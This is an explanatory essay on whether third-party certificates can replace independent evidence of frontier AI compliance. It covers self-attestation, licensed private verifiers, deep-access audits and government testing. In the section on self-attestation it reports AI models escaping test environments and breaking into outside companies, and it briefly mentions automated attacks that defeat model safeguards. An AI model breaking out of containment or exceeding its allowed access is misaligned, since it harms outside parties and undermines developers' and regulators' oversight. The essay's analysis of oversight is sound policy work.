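# Whether third-party certification can replace independent evidence of AI compliance

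## What a certificate says and what evidence shows

In third-party certification, an outside body examines a company or product against a stated requirement and, if satisfied, signs a statement that it passes. Regulators and buyers rely on these statements for workplace equipment, household appliances and much else, partly because they cannot check everything themselves. Governments now have to decide whether certification will also work for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

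The decision at issue is whether an authority should let outsiders use a developer's model. Its permission is an access licence, whether that is a formal document or an understanding that the developer will not release the model without approval. The authority has either a signed conclusion that the developer meets its safety and legal obligations, or the material that would support one, such as test results, logs, and records of who approved what and when. This material is much longer than the one-page conclusion, is often confidential, and takes experts to read.

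"Third-party access" here means use of the model by customers, business partners or government agencies. The same phrase often refers to an assessor's access to the model and the developer's records in order to test them. California's law on frontier developers separates the two in its definition of "deploy". According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, but not when the third party's main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. An assessor's access comes before the licence and informs it, and the licence then gives customers access.

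### Who vouches for whom

The standard vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard for people who test, inspect and certify. It defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that something meets specified requirements, and it classifies those who do this by their interest in the result. A first party provides the thing being assessed, or is that thing. A second party has a user's interest in it. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in it.

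Under this classification, a consultant whom the developer hires and controls is a first party, even if the consultant's report carries another firm's name. A regulator counts as a second party, as purchasers do, because it represents the interests of users. A government institute that tests a model before ruling on it is therefore not a third party, even though its results are independent of the developer.

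A self-attestation is a developer's signed statement that it or its model meets a requirement; ISO/IEC call this a declaration. Third-party certification is the same kind of statement from a third party, who usually issues it without the underlying evidence. Accreditation is formal recognition by an authoritative body that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. That body's authority may come from a government, but ISO/IEC also allow it to come from contracts or market acceptance. The EU has a related category, the notified body, which is an outside assessor that a member state designates. The relying party is whoever acts on the certificate, whether the licensing authority, a court, an insurer or a customer.

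A developer's own statement that it complies is a supplier's declaration. Such declarations generally suit cases where non-conformity would do little harm, where suitable penalties exist, or where the bad product can be taken off the market, according to *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018).

Audits and tests are activities, and people often confuse them with the statements that follow. ISO/IEC defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object of the audit meets the requirements. For audits of frontier developers, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also requires the auditor to have deep, secure access to non-public information. Neither an audit nor a test is an attestation, because someone still has to review the results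 and decide to sign a statement.

Independent evidence means test results or records that someone outside the developer's control has obtained or checked, and that others can re-examine. The last condition matters because, even if a laboratory report is excellent, the relying party has to take its quality on trust when only the certifier will ever read it.

### From requirement to signature

Suppose a rule prohibits a model from giving attackers serious help in breaking into computer networks.

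Someone first has to turn the rule into a claim an assessor could check. "Serious help" is too vague, so the developer makes the narrower claim that the model, with its safeguards on, refuses requests in a listed set of categories. Anything outside the list is excluded before testing starts. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element will not provide confidence in the pot's electrical safety, however honest the test.

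A test of the claim then produces data about a sample. The laboratory tries a few thousand requests on one version of the model with one set of safeguards. Inspection in manufacturing has the same limit. Carnahan and Phelps note that it generally shows conformity only for the items inspected or the lot they came from. A coffee-pot factory can argue that the next pot will resemble the last. The argument that a language model will handle untested requests like the tested ones is weaker, because users choose their own requests and some look for ones that get past the safeguards.

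The assessor works from what the developer lets it see. Brundage and colleagues report that developers who grant access to non-public information typically do so through bespoke contracts, on terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. If the assessor was refused training records, or had only a week to work, a party relying on the certificate may never find out.

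The next stage is signing the certificate, which ISO/IEC split into a review of whether the work was suitable and sufficient, a decision, and the attestation itself. The decision reduces graded findings to a yes or no, so a model that barely passed gets the same certificate as one that passed by a wide margin, and the assessor's doubts stay in the file. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), a public register entry for one AI developer's certificate, gives the company's name, the standard and its version, and a date in October 2025, but no findings or account of what the auditors looked at.

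The model may have changed by the time the relying party acts. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate when it was reached can mislead within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. The certifier can repeat the assessment at intervals (surveillance) and suspend or withdraw its statement, but both remedies depend on how regularly it reassesses the model. An attestation also does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee, as ISO/IEC note.

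Accreditation covers only the assessor's competence and impartiality. The accreditor does not recheck the assessor's finding about a particular model. Carnahan and Phelps point out that accreditation bodies attest to their own compliance with the standard for accreditation bodies, so the hierarchy ends in self-attestation, although accreditors also assess one another.

A certifier may have gathered independent evidence by running tests, reading logs and interviewing staff. The dispute is then over whether the relying party must see that evidence, or have someone it chooses check it, before acting. Disclosure can also be partial. Brundage and colleagues would give outsiders a summary or redacted version of the report, while the full version goes to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. But if the certifier only read the developer's paperwork and believed it,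 no independent evidence exists, and disclosing the certifier's files would not provide any.

### Four things a certificate can cover

The word "certified" is of little use unless the reader knows what the certifier examined. European Accreditation's *Clients reference to certification body* quotes the international rule for certifiers of management systems, which says that a mark must leave no ambiguity about what was certified or who certified it. For an AI developer, a certificate could cover the company's management system, its adherence to its own safety framework, the adequacy of that framework, or the behaviour of a model.

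Developers already hold certificates for their management systems, the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation runs its work. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for such systems in AI. In management-system certification generally, auditors compare an organisation's documented policies with the standard, then keep checking that the organisation follows them. In January 2025, Anthropic announced a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 (Anthropic, 2025). Schellman, a certification firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued it. Accreditors use a standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, which covers details such as how long an audit should take, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025).

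BSI, a certifier with an interest in promoting ISO/IEC 42001, concedes that the standard does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation. According to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, one reason is that the standard is mainly about organisational practices, while the EU AI Act targets the development and deployment of individual AI systems. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) reports a more basic criticism from an expert working group. The group found that early drafts of AI management standards covered how an organisation makes and implements decisions, but gave no clear direction on whether those decisions should aim at safety, trustworthiness, efficiency or profit.

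Certifiers in other fields know that buyers readily mistake a management-system certificate for a product certificate. BIS (2020), the Indian standards bureau, tells its auditors that firms must not use management-system marks in a way that suggests product conformity, though a firm may say that a product came from a plant with a certified management system. IBM was less careful when it said its own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate "validates that IBM Granite aligns with internationally recognized best practices", since Granite is a family of models and the certificate covers a management system. According to the same announcement, the whole process took less than three months, with no non-conformities.

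A safety framework is a developer's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. The rules cover which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, what results trigger extra safeguards, and how it reviews release decisions. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and comply with it. To certify adherence, an assessor would look for records that the company ran each test and obtained each approval the framework requires. A sound management system makes adherence more likely but doesn't prove it. A company with good release procedures can still waive one under deadline pressure for an important model, and an auditor who samples the company's work may never examine that release.

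Adequacy is whether a developer that followed the rules exactly would keep the risk acceptably low. SB 53 requires each large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic capabilities. A developer could set those thresholds so high that none of its models ever reached them, and a certificate of adherence would then be accurate but nearly useless. Assessing adequacy therefore requires a standard from outside the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to measure developers against regulations and industry best practice as well as the developers' own policies, but admit that this presupposes meaningful standards.

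Even an adequate framework, faithfully followed, is only a plan for finding out how a model behaves and responding to it, and the prescribed tests can miss something. ISO/IEC use "verification" for confirming that a claim about existing events or results is true, and "validation" for confirming that a claim about a future use is plausible. A certifier can verify that a model refused certain requests last month. But the licensing authority wants to know how the model will behave in customers' hands next month, and a certifier can at most confirm that a claim about that is plausible.

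A model can also do well in every test while its developer guards it so poorly that thieves copy it and strip out the safeguards, so good test results don't show that the developer's practices are sound. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to examine one component and draw a conclusion about the whole. They argue that risk comes from software, hardware and governance together.

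### How far a certificate should move its reader

A certificate's value to its reader depends on how many times more likely a compliant developer is to get one than a non-compliant developer.

likelihood ratio = P(certificate | compliant) ÷ P(certificate | non-compliant)

By Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the odds of compliance by this ratio. As a hypothetical example, suppose that an authority starts out 80% confident that a developer complies, which is odds of 4 to 1, and that certifiers pass 95% of compliant developers. Among 100 such developers, 80 comply and 76 of those receive certificates. If certifiers also pass 60% of the 20 non-compliant developers, another 12 receive certificates. Then 76 of the 88 certified developers comply, so a certificate raises the authority's confidence only from 80% to about 86%. If certifiers pass only 5% of the non-compliant developers, just one of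 them receives a certificate, and a certificate raises the authority's confidence to about 99% (76 of 77).

| Share of non-compliant developers that get a certificate | Likelihood ratio | Belief in compliance after a certificate | Belief in compliance after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 86% | 33% |
| 20% | 4.75 | 95% | 20% |
| 5% | 19 | 99% | 17% |

The strength of a certificate as evidence depends mostly on the denominator, the rate at which the certifier passes noncompliant developers. If the lax certifier in the second row passed every compliant developer instead of 95% of them, a certificate would raise the authority's belief in compliance to 87% instead of 86%. A refusal from the same certifier is far more informative, since it cuts that belief from 80% to 33%, but a developer that can choose what it shows will not volunteer a refusal.

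The ratio also depends on what the reader is trying to find out. If developers of dangerous models keep their procedures in as good order as other developers do, an authority asking about model behaviour can still be in the top row of the table, even when the certifier has assessed management systems scrupulously and correctly.

A reader cannot get the lower number from the certificate, but can estimate it from how often companies the certifier passed later turned out to be in breach. The reader can also examine the evidence behind the certificate and judge how hard it would have been for a bad developer to pass. The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, a four-step scale of how much confidence an audit supports, would give readers a rough label for the same thing. In a field where failures come to light, a certifier's long record might well be enough without the evidence,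 but frontier AI auditing is too young for any certifier to have one.

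## The case for relying on certificates

Certificates don't have a long track record, so their supporters argue from incentives. Some would let an authority accept the developer's own signed statement, because the government can punish a false one. Others would have it accept a certificate from a private assessor that could lose its government licence. Under both schemes, the authority would approve a model's release without examining the test results itself.

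### Self-attestation backed by penalties

A developer's staff trained the model, ran most of the tests on it and keep the logs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, says that internal teams "possess deep knowledge of their systems and development processes", and that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" internal safety work. To repeat even one of the developer's tests, an outsider may need a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which the Forum says is often difficult to arrange. The Forum adds that few organisations can do such work well, and that their research designs differ enough to make results hard to compare. An authority that insists on outside evidence may therefore wait longer and learn less than one that asks the developer.

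Giving evidence to outsiders also creates a security risk, because each outside body that holds it is one more place it could leak from. The Forum wants assessors to receive only the information they need, and wants to protect training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Some tests work best on a version of the model with fewer safeguards than the public one, and a detailed description of the safeguards could help an attacker get past them.

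If the authority doesn't see the evidence, something else has to keep the developer honest. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points to the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge by leading developers. Because the companies made their promises in public, agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could punish a company that broke them. Cato thinks this gives the government "enough teeth to punish bad actors" and still lets companies change their methods as their models change. The authority also wouldn't have to write technical rules.

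Neither organisation defends self-attestation on its own. Cato likes the pledge partly because it includes an outside auditor, whom the developer chooses and the government does not license. Cato argues that a court could later use the audits on file to tell recklessness from a true accident. The Forum was writing about safety tests and set regulatory compliance aside. It also says assessors who rerun a developer's tests can find coding errors, biased scoring, and results that change with small differences in a prompt. An honest developer can make all of these mistakes, so its deep knowledge is a weaker reason to take its word than it first appears.

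The threat of punishment works only if someone is likely to discover a false statement. A developer that cared only about money would sign one whenever

gain from signing > probability of detection × penalty

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors. Daniel King, of the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, describes the bill's top tier as developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, which is at least $4.6 million a day. If the chance of detection were one in five, the expected fine for a single violation would be at most $200,000 a day, which is small relative to that revenue. These figures don't prove that lying would pay, because a company caught lying would also lose customers and might face several charges at once.

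Those odds may be poor. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues that no independent institution would have discovered these incidents if the companies had kept quiet. Freedman and Hadfield both campaign for licensed verifiers. They slightly overstate the OpenAI case, since Hugging Face's security team also noticed suspicious activity, but as they say, nobody detected the Anthropic break-ins at the time.

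The Anthropic case is a problem even for someone who trusts developers completely, because during those months the company could have sincerely signed a false statement that its tests had harmed no outsiders. A penalty might make a signer search the logs more carefully before signing, but it cannot deter a mistake the signer doesn't know about. The penalty could also discourage the kind of search that turned up the break-ins, unless companies that report their own failures are treated more leniently.

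Penalties also come after the harm, and frontier AI may fall outside the cases that NIST's primer describes as suitable for a supplier's declaration. A developer can cut off access to a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't retrieve stolen weights or reverse a biological attack, and no company could pay a fine in proportion to a large enough catastrophe. Self-attestation is reasonable for a duty such as publishing a report, where anyone can see a breach and the developer can correct it, but it is much weaker support for a claim that a model will not help cause mass deaths.

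Cato concedes that the Accord leaves other gaps. It doesn't specify who decides whether a company's controls are "robust", what sanctions the government may impose, or whether a good audit protects a company from legal action. New developers that haven't signed it have made no commitment. Courts might treat the pledge as the standard of care for the whole industry, but Cato expects that to take time.

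### Regulatory markets

The best-known scheme for licensed private assessors comes from Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, one of the companies the scheme would regulate. They published an early version as *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Their fuller account, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), identifies two gaps in AI governance. Governments struggle to turn legal goals into technical requirements, and when they leave the job to industry standards bodies, unelected engineers end up making political choices, such as how much risk to accept for a given benefit. Hadfield and Clark would keep those choices with governments and have private firms compete to find ways of carrying them out.

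One of Hadfield and Clark's examples is the risk that someone uses a frontier model to help make a biological weapon. The government first decides what outcome it wants. For self-driving cars this could be a maximum accident rate. Nobody has a comparable number for bioweapons, so they propose the principle that a tester's work should justify "high confidence" that even state-of-the-art attacks on the model will not make non-state groups more capable of producing dangerous toxins. A government-appointed expert group decides what "high confidence" means and raises or refines the requirement as it learns more.

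The government also sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing organization. Businesses and nonprofits that apply for licences choose their own testing methods, and the expert group judges whether those methods are good enough. One applicant might recruit specialists to question the model, while another might train a second model to find strings of characters that defeat the first model's safeguards.

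Each developer must then choose a licensed company and pay for its services, though it may switch to another. Hadfield and Clark call these companies private regulators because, in addition to certifying, they can impose requirements on their clients and collect fines with the government's authorisation.

From then on, the government checks the private regulators. It audits their results and can suspend, revoke or attach conditions to their licences. Hadfield and Clark think this may be easier than regulating an industry directly, because a government might watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. The private regulators would also have a reason to report a rival that was winning customers by being lenient.

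The scheme could also spare developers from repeating the process in every country. In another of their examples, seven private regulators assess facial recognition systems by different methods, and each country licenses only the regulators whose methods it trusts. A company that picks a regulator licensed in three countries can sell in all three, even if the countries disagree about what counts as fair. A frontier developer could then open its records to one assessor instead of several governments.

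### Fathom's opt-in version

The policy writer Dean Ball proposed a related idea, "private governance". Fathom, a nonprofit that Andrew Freedman co-founded, turned it into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites Hadfield and Clark's paper as one of its main inspirations, and also relies on competing private bodies to hold developers to an elevated standard of care.

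Under the plan Freedman set out for Fathom, a state attorney general licenses private bodies that are independent of the industry and technically credible. A developer that wants a certificate applies to one of these bodies, which examines how the developer handles risk and certifies that it follows best practice for preventing injury and property damage. The body can later withdraw the certificate, and the attorney general can withdraw the body's licence. Fathom now calls these bodies independent verification organizations, or IVOs.

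Certification is voluntary, so Fathom would reward it with an affirmative defence in tort. If someone sues a certified developer over an injury or damaged property, the developer can cite its certificate as a defence, unless it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* also describes the certificate as a "gold standard" seal that helps safer companies win business.

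The two proposals give the private body different powers. Hadfield and Clark's regulator can fine developers, which are legally required to have a regulator. Keller Scholl points out in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that Fathom's verifier has no serious penalty short of withdrawing the certificate, which also ends its income from that client. An opt-in scheme also reveals less to a licensing authority, because a developer that expects to fail can choose not to apply and then looks the same as one that never wanted the protection.

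Fathom has since moved closer to Hadfield and Clark on the most serious risks. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (June 2026) says the stakes are "too high to leave participation optional" for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and self-improving AI. It would keep verification voluntary for ordinary injury and property damage. Legislators have mostly started with voluntary verification. California's SB 813, for example, provides for the state to designate verifiers but does not require developers to use them.

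The liability protection conflicts with the argument for self-attestation. Cato is willing to trust a developer's promise because someone can make the developer pay afterwards, while Fathom would weaken that threat to get the developer to submit to verification. If the verifier does its job, the public may well be better off, since an inspection can prevent harm and a lawsuit usually comes after it. But if the verifier is careless, an injured person may lose in court because of a certificate the verifier should not have issued. The exceptions for recklessness and deceit don't cover a developer that was merely negligent.

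### Expertise and politics

Supporters of licensed verifiers say that governments can't do this work themselves. Fathom says most government regulators lack the technical capacity to deal with AI's complexity. Hadfield and Clark go further, arguing that hiring good engineers would not be enough because public employees lack the incentives and support to invent new testing methods. They say private investors could back several methods at once and accept that some will fail. Freedman and Hadfield add that most of the expertise is now inside the developers, and that steady demand for verification would draw some of it out. They count METR and Apollo Research, which already test frontier models, as part of the existing talent.

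A market might eventually supply these experts, but Fathom acknowledges in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that the field is still young. Experts will also be of little use if developers don't let them see anything. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of developers withholding details of their models and demanding results on very short deadlines. A licence would not change this unless the law also gave verifiers a right to the records. Otherwise, developers could take their business to whichever verifier asked for the least.

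Governments would still need their own experts. Hadfield and Clark accept this, since an official who cannot judge a test also cannot judge the company that designed it. But under their scheme a government would need fewer experts, because it would have fewer organisations to watch.

The other claimed advantage is that licensed verifiers could, in Freedman's words, quoted by Scholl, "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Elected governments would decide how much risk is acceptable, and verifiers would report whether a model stays within that limit. Kalkar and colleagues similarly say that verifiers should not decide for themselves which risks call for regulation.

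Scholl doubts that the insulation would hold. He notes that vaccines are safe and that the evidence for this has not kept them out of politics. The separation is also easier to maintain for some requirements than others. If the government sets a maximum accident rate, a verifier only has to count accidents. In the bioweapons example, somebody has to decide how hard to attack the model, when to stop, and whether the result deserves "high confidence". Politicians who want a model released could pressure the expert group that makes these judgements, or a verifier that needs its licence renewed.

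A verifier can still make political interference more visible. If it publishes a finding that a model failed, an authority can approve the model anyway but will have to do so openly. This advantage disappears if only the authority and the developer can read the finding.

### Whether verifiers compete on quality

Some supporters expect competition to make verifiers more rigorous. Freedman, in a statement for Fathom on the FRONTIER Act, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". King argues that each verifier will build a track record, and that no developer will want one that is known to be slow or incompetent, or that charges more. But developers' preference for fast, inexpensive verifiers gives verifiers no reason to be thorough, and one that overlooks serious problems might suit some developers well.

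Hadfield and Clark say explicitly that private regulators do not compete on quality, meaning how well they achieve public goals. Developers choose between them on cost and efficiency, and the government controls quality by licensing only those that achieve the required outcomes. Scholl's main objection is that verifiers would do the minimum the government demands and otherwise compete on speed and price. This is close to what Hadfield and Clark intend, provided that the minimum is high and the government enforces it. Their proposal therefore depends almost entirely on the threat to withdraw licences.

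To carry out that threat, a government has to know which verifiers are failing. With self-driving cars, it can compare the accident rates of each regulator's clients, but it can't wait for a series of biological attacks to find out whose certificates were unsound. In an example about drones, Hadfield and Clark suggest that officials could try to break into systems a private regulator has approved. For frontier models, this would mean that the government retests some that verifiers had passed.

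If one in five of a verifier's certificates is unsound, and a retest always exposes an unsound one, the chance that *n* randomly chosen retests catch at least one is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. This is 89% for ten retests but only 49% for three. A verifier with two or three frontier developers as clients may not certify ten models in a year, so it could be careless for some time before anyone noticed. Real retests would also miss some unsound certificates.

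With retesting, the authority could accept most certificates without seeing the evidence behind them, but only because the government had collected independent evidence on a sample of them. Hadfield and Clark's scheme therefore still needs independent evidence, though less than a case-by-case review would.

The government must also be willing to act on what it finds. Hadfield and Clark say that their model "cannot fix a lack of political will", and cite credit ratings before 2008 and the Boeing 737 MAX as failures of government oversight. Revoking a licence would be especially awkward in a small market. If the verifier had certified most of the leading models, their developers would all need a new verifier at once, and the government would have good reason to issue only a warning.

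### The bottleneck objection

Critics also worry that a licensing system would protect the leading companies. AEI, a free-market think tank, makes this argument about government approval schemes. Incumbents such as OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb the costs of complying before release much more easily than startups, so a licence requirement may keep startups out. Private verifiers could have the same effect. Connecticut's pilot programme allows at most five, and the Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can currently assess frontier models rigorously and securely. If every developer needed a certificate, developers with long-standing contracts would probably get theirs first.

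Cato proposes not licensing auditors at all. Any competent firm could then enter the market, and a startup would not have to wait for one of a few approved auditors. But the authority could no longer threaten to revoke an auditor's licence, so it would be giving up its main protection against lenient certificates to shorten the wait.

Hadfield and Clark would keep the licences and regulate the market. They suggest enforcing competition law, making it easy to switch between regulators, and possibly limiting each regulator's share of the market. They also expect a global market to support more regulators than a national one. But they acknowledge that competition is hard to sustain when only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI, and the most advanced models come from a few developers.

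King would spare smaller companies from most of the requirements. Under the FRONTIER Act, only very large developers would need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety practices are adequate. The next tier would need only an auditor to confirm that they follow their own published frameworks, and companies that don't build frontier models would have no duties. Fathom replies that verification should help small developers, who can't afford the lawyers needed to comply with dozens of conflicting state laws. If states recognised one another's certificates, a startup would need only one.

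These replies deal fairly well with the worry about startups, but they do less about the shortage of verifiers at the top, where the risks are greatest. Fathom leaves open whether there should be one verifier or many, and says a competitive marketplace "fits the voluntary tier more naturally than the mandatory one". A single mandatory verifier would have no rivals to undercut it, which removes one reason to be lenient. But it would be almost impossible to dismiss, and developers would have nowhere else to go if it was slow or wrong.

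Exempting smaller companies also has a drawback, because a company's size is a poor guide to what its model can do. King points out that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion on development and still avoid the strictest tier because it had no revenue yet. An authority deciding whether to let outsiders use that venture's model would have no verifier's judgement of its safety practices to rely on.

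## The case for requiring independent evidence

Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market works only if the government retests some of the models that private regulators have approved. Other writers would require independent evidence for every approval. They think an authority should act on a certificate only if someone outside the developer's control has examined the evidence behind it and someone else can check that examiner's work.

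Supporters of requiring independent evidence disagree about who should examine AI systems. Some want private auditors with much deeper access than outside assessors usually get. Others want the state to run the tests, or at least to decide what the results mean.

### Private auditors with deep access

Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", because this has worked poorly in other industries. Many of the relevant details are legitimately secret, so instead of full publication they want auditors to read the confidential material on everyone else's behalf, as financial auditors already do.

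The public would still get a signed conclusion, but it would differ from an ordinary certificate in how much work the auditor had to do first and who could punish the auditor for doing it badly. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming results from tests the developer had picked. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor, and staff would have to wait before moving between developers and auditors. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of US listed companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

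Only the top level of the paper's four-level scale would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the developer, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Even a very good audit today therefore depends partly on trusting the company. Several of the paper's co-authors also work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models and would probably get more work if the proposal succeeded.

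Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, consider a narrower kind of outside review, which checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework. They expect these reviews to improve compliance as well as measure it. Research on auditing suggests that employees do better work when they expect an audit, and that some tell a reviewer about problems they have not shared with senior management.

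Other employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, worry about breaching their confidentiality agreements, or stand to make money from a release. The company also has a legal reason to avoid awkward findings, since a review showing that it knew of a danger and did nothing could help someone prove negligence. Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous reporting, private interviews and protection for whistleblowers.

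Vague frameworks are another obstacle. OpenAI described the risk thresholds in its first framework as "speculative", and a reviewer can't tell whether a company has crossed a threshold it hasn't defined. Homewood and colleagues want companies to state in advance which result will trigger which action. They also suggest that reviewers list the commitments that were too vague to check, which would be useful to an authority even if it learned nothing else from the review.

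Few reviewers have all the necessary skills. Homewood and colleagues rate evaluation firms such as METR high on AI expertise and low on compliance work, and the Big Four accounting firms the reverse. The researchers' more demanding designs therefore combine an accounting firm with AI specialists or other experts.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and evaluation firm | Big Four firm and domain experts |
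| Material examined | Public documents, organisation charts and similar | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also daily operations, codebases and monitoring systems |
| Method | Apply the framework as written | Turn it into a short list of controls and check each | Turn it into a full list of controls and check each |
| Published | That a review took place | Overall result | Summary report |
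| Shared privately with key stakeholders | Nothing | Summary report | Detailed results |
| Effect on the company's plans | None | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist review would be nearly useless to a licensing authority, because a company could fail it, truthfully announce that a review had taken place, and release its model on schedule. The comprehensive version would give the authority information it could use, but only if the company counted the authority as a key stakeholder.

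In all three versions, the company still hires the reviewer. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that auditors want to keep large clients, and they advise against using a reviewer who also sells the company consulting or model evaluations. This advice is sensible, but it could exclude some of the few firms that understand frontier models.

### Testing by the state

Scholl doubts that paid verifiers in any market will put safety first. His worry that they will compete on speed and cost is stronger for AI than for buildings. Someone buying a building wants a strict fire inspection because they would lose the building in a fire. A company buying AI services may be happy with a lenient verifier, because much of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

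Scholl cites the credit-rating agencies before 2008 as a precedent. Banks paid the agencies and could take their loan packages elsewhere if one refused a top rating. The agencies also had government certification, but the penalties came years later and never threatened their survival. Assigning verifiers at random would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one, though Scholl points out that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. A government that cared more about honest findings than about new methods might accept that tradeoff.

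Scholl doesn't say who should do the testing instead, and his argument also applies to the private auditors that Brundage and colleagues want. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, quoted in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Companies and governments could pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. This would reduce the financial pressure, but a developer could still refuse to readmit a critic unless the law gave evaluators a right of access.

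Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government to review AI models itself. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, he said in November 2026 that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to the most powerful models before their first release, and again after substantial changes. Developers would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

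The NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model. This goes well beyond the June 2026 executive order, under which developers volunteer models for government testing. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have also discussed a power to block unsafe models.

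Gottheimer's bill would give the authority much better evidence about dangerous capabilities than a certificate would, but it would do less to establish whether a company follows its own safety rules. The bill also allows the developer to deploy the model if the government misses its deadline, so if the NSA is understaffed, a model could be deployed before anyone outside the company has finished testing it.

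The NSA's assessments of AI models also need an independent check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the executive order for letting the agency's director both set the classified standard for cyber capabilities and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the agency would have the expertise and access to catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the models, while agencies with security clearance keep the final decision.

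These centres have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. They could probably be trusted to tell the NSA that a developer's model had failed. But they depend on the government, so it would be harder for them to say in public that the NSA had made a bad decision.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, two developers offered much of the access that auditors had asked for. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He said Anthropic would provide desks, badges and laptops, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Sam Altman quickly made the same commitment for OpenAI.

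More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter that month asking for standards of independence. They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that each company admit several evaluation groups and give them the same access as its own safety staff. Two groups looking at the same records could catch each other's mistakes, and the authority wouldn't have to depend on a single evaluator.

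Governments made similar requests in a joint statement, published in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It calls for mandatory testing before deployment, and for independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks. Twenty-two leaders signed at first, and support later grew to nearly 30 countries. However, the statement asks companies to put these requirements in their own safety protocols. It isn't binding, and the United States and China were not among the first signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

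In November, nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The signatories promise compliance with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities, with independent third-party evaluation. But the developers' own pledge is to support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements, so a developer could keep it without changing anything.

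Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had opposed such commercial ties in an open letter. In October, Anthropic also gave a six-person team from METR employee-level access, an arrangement closer to what Amodei had promised.

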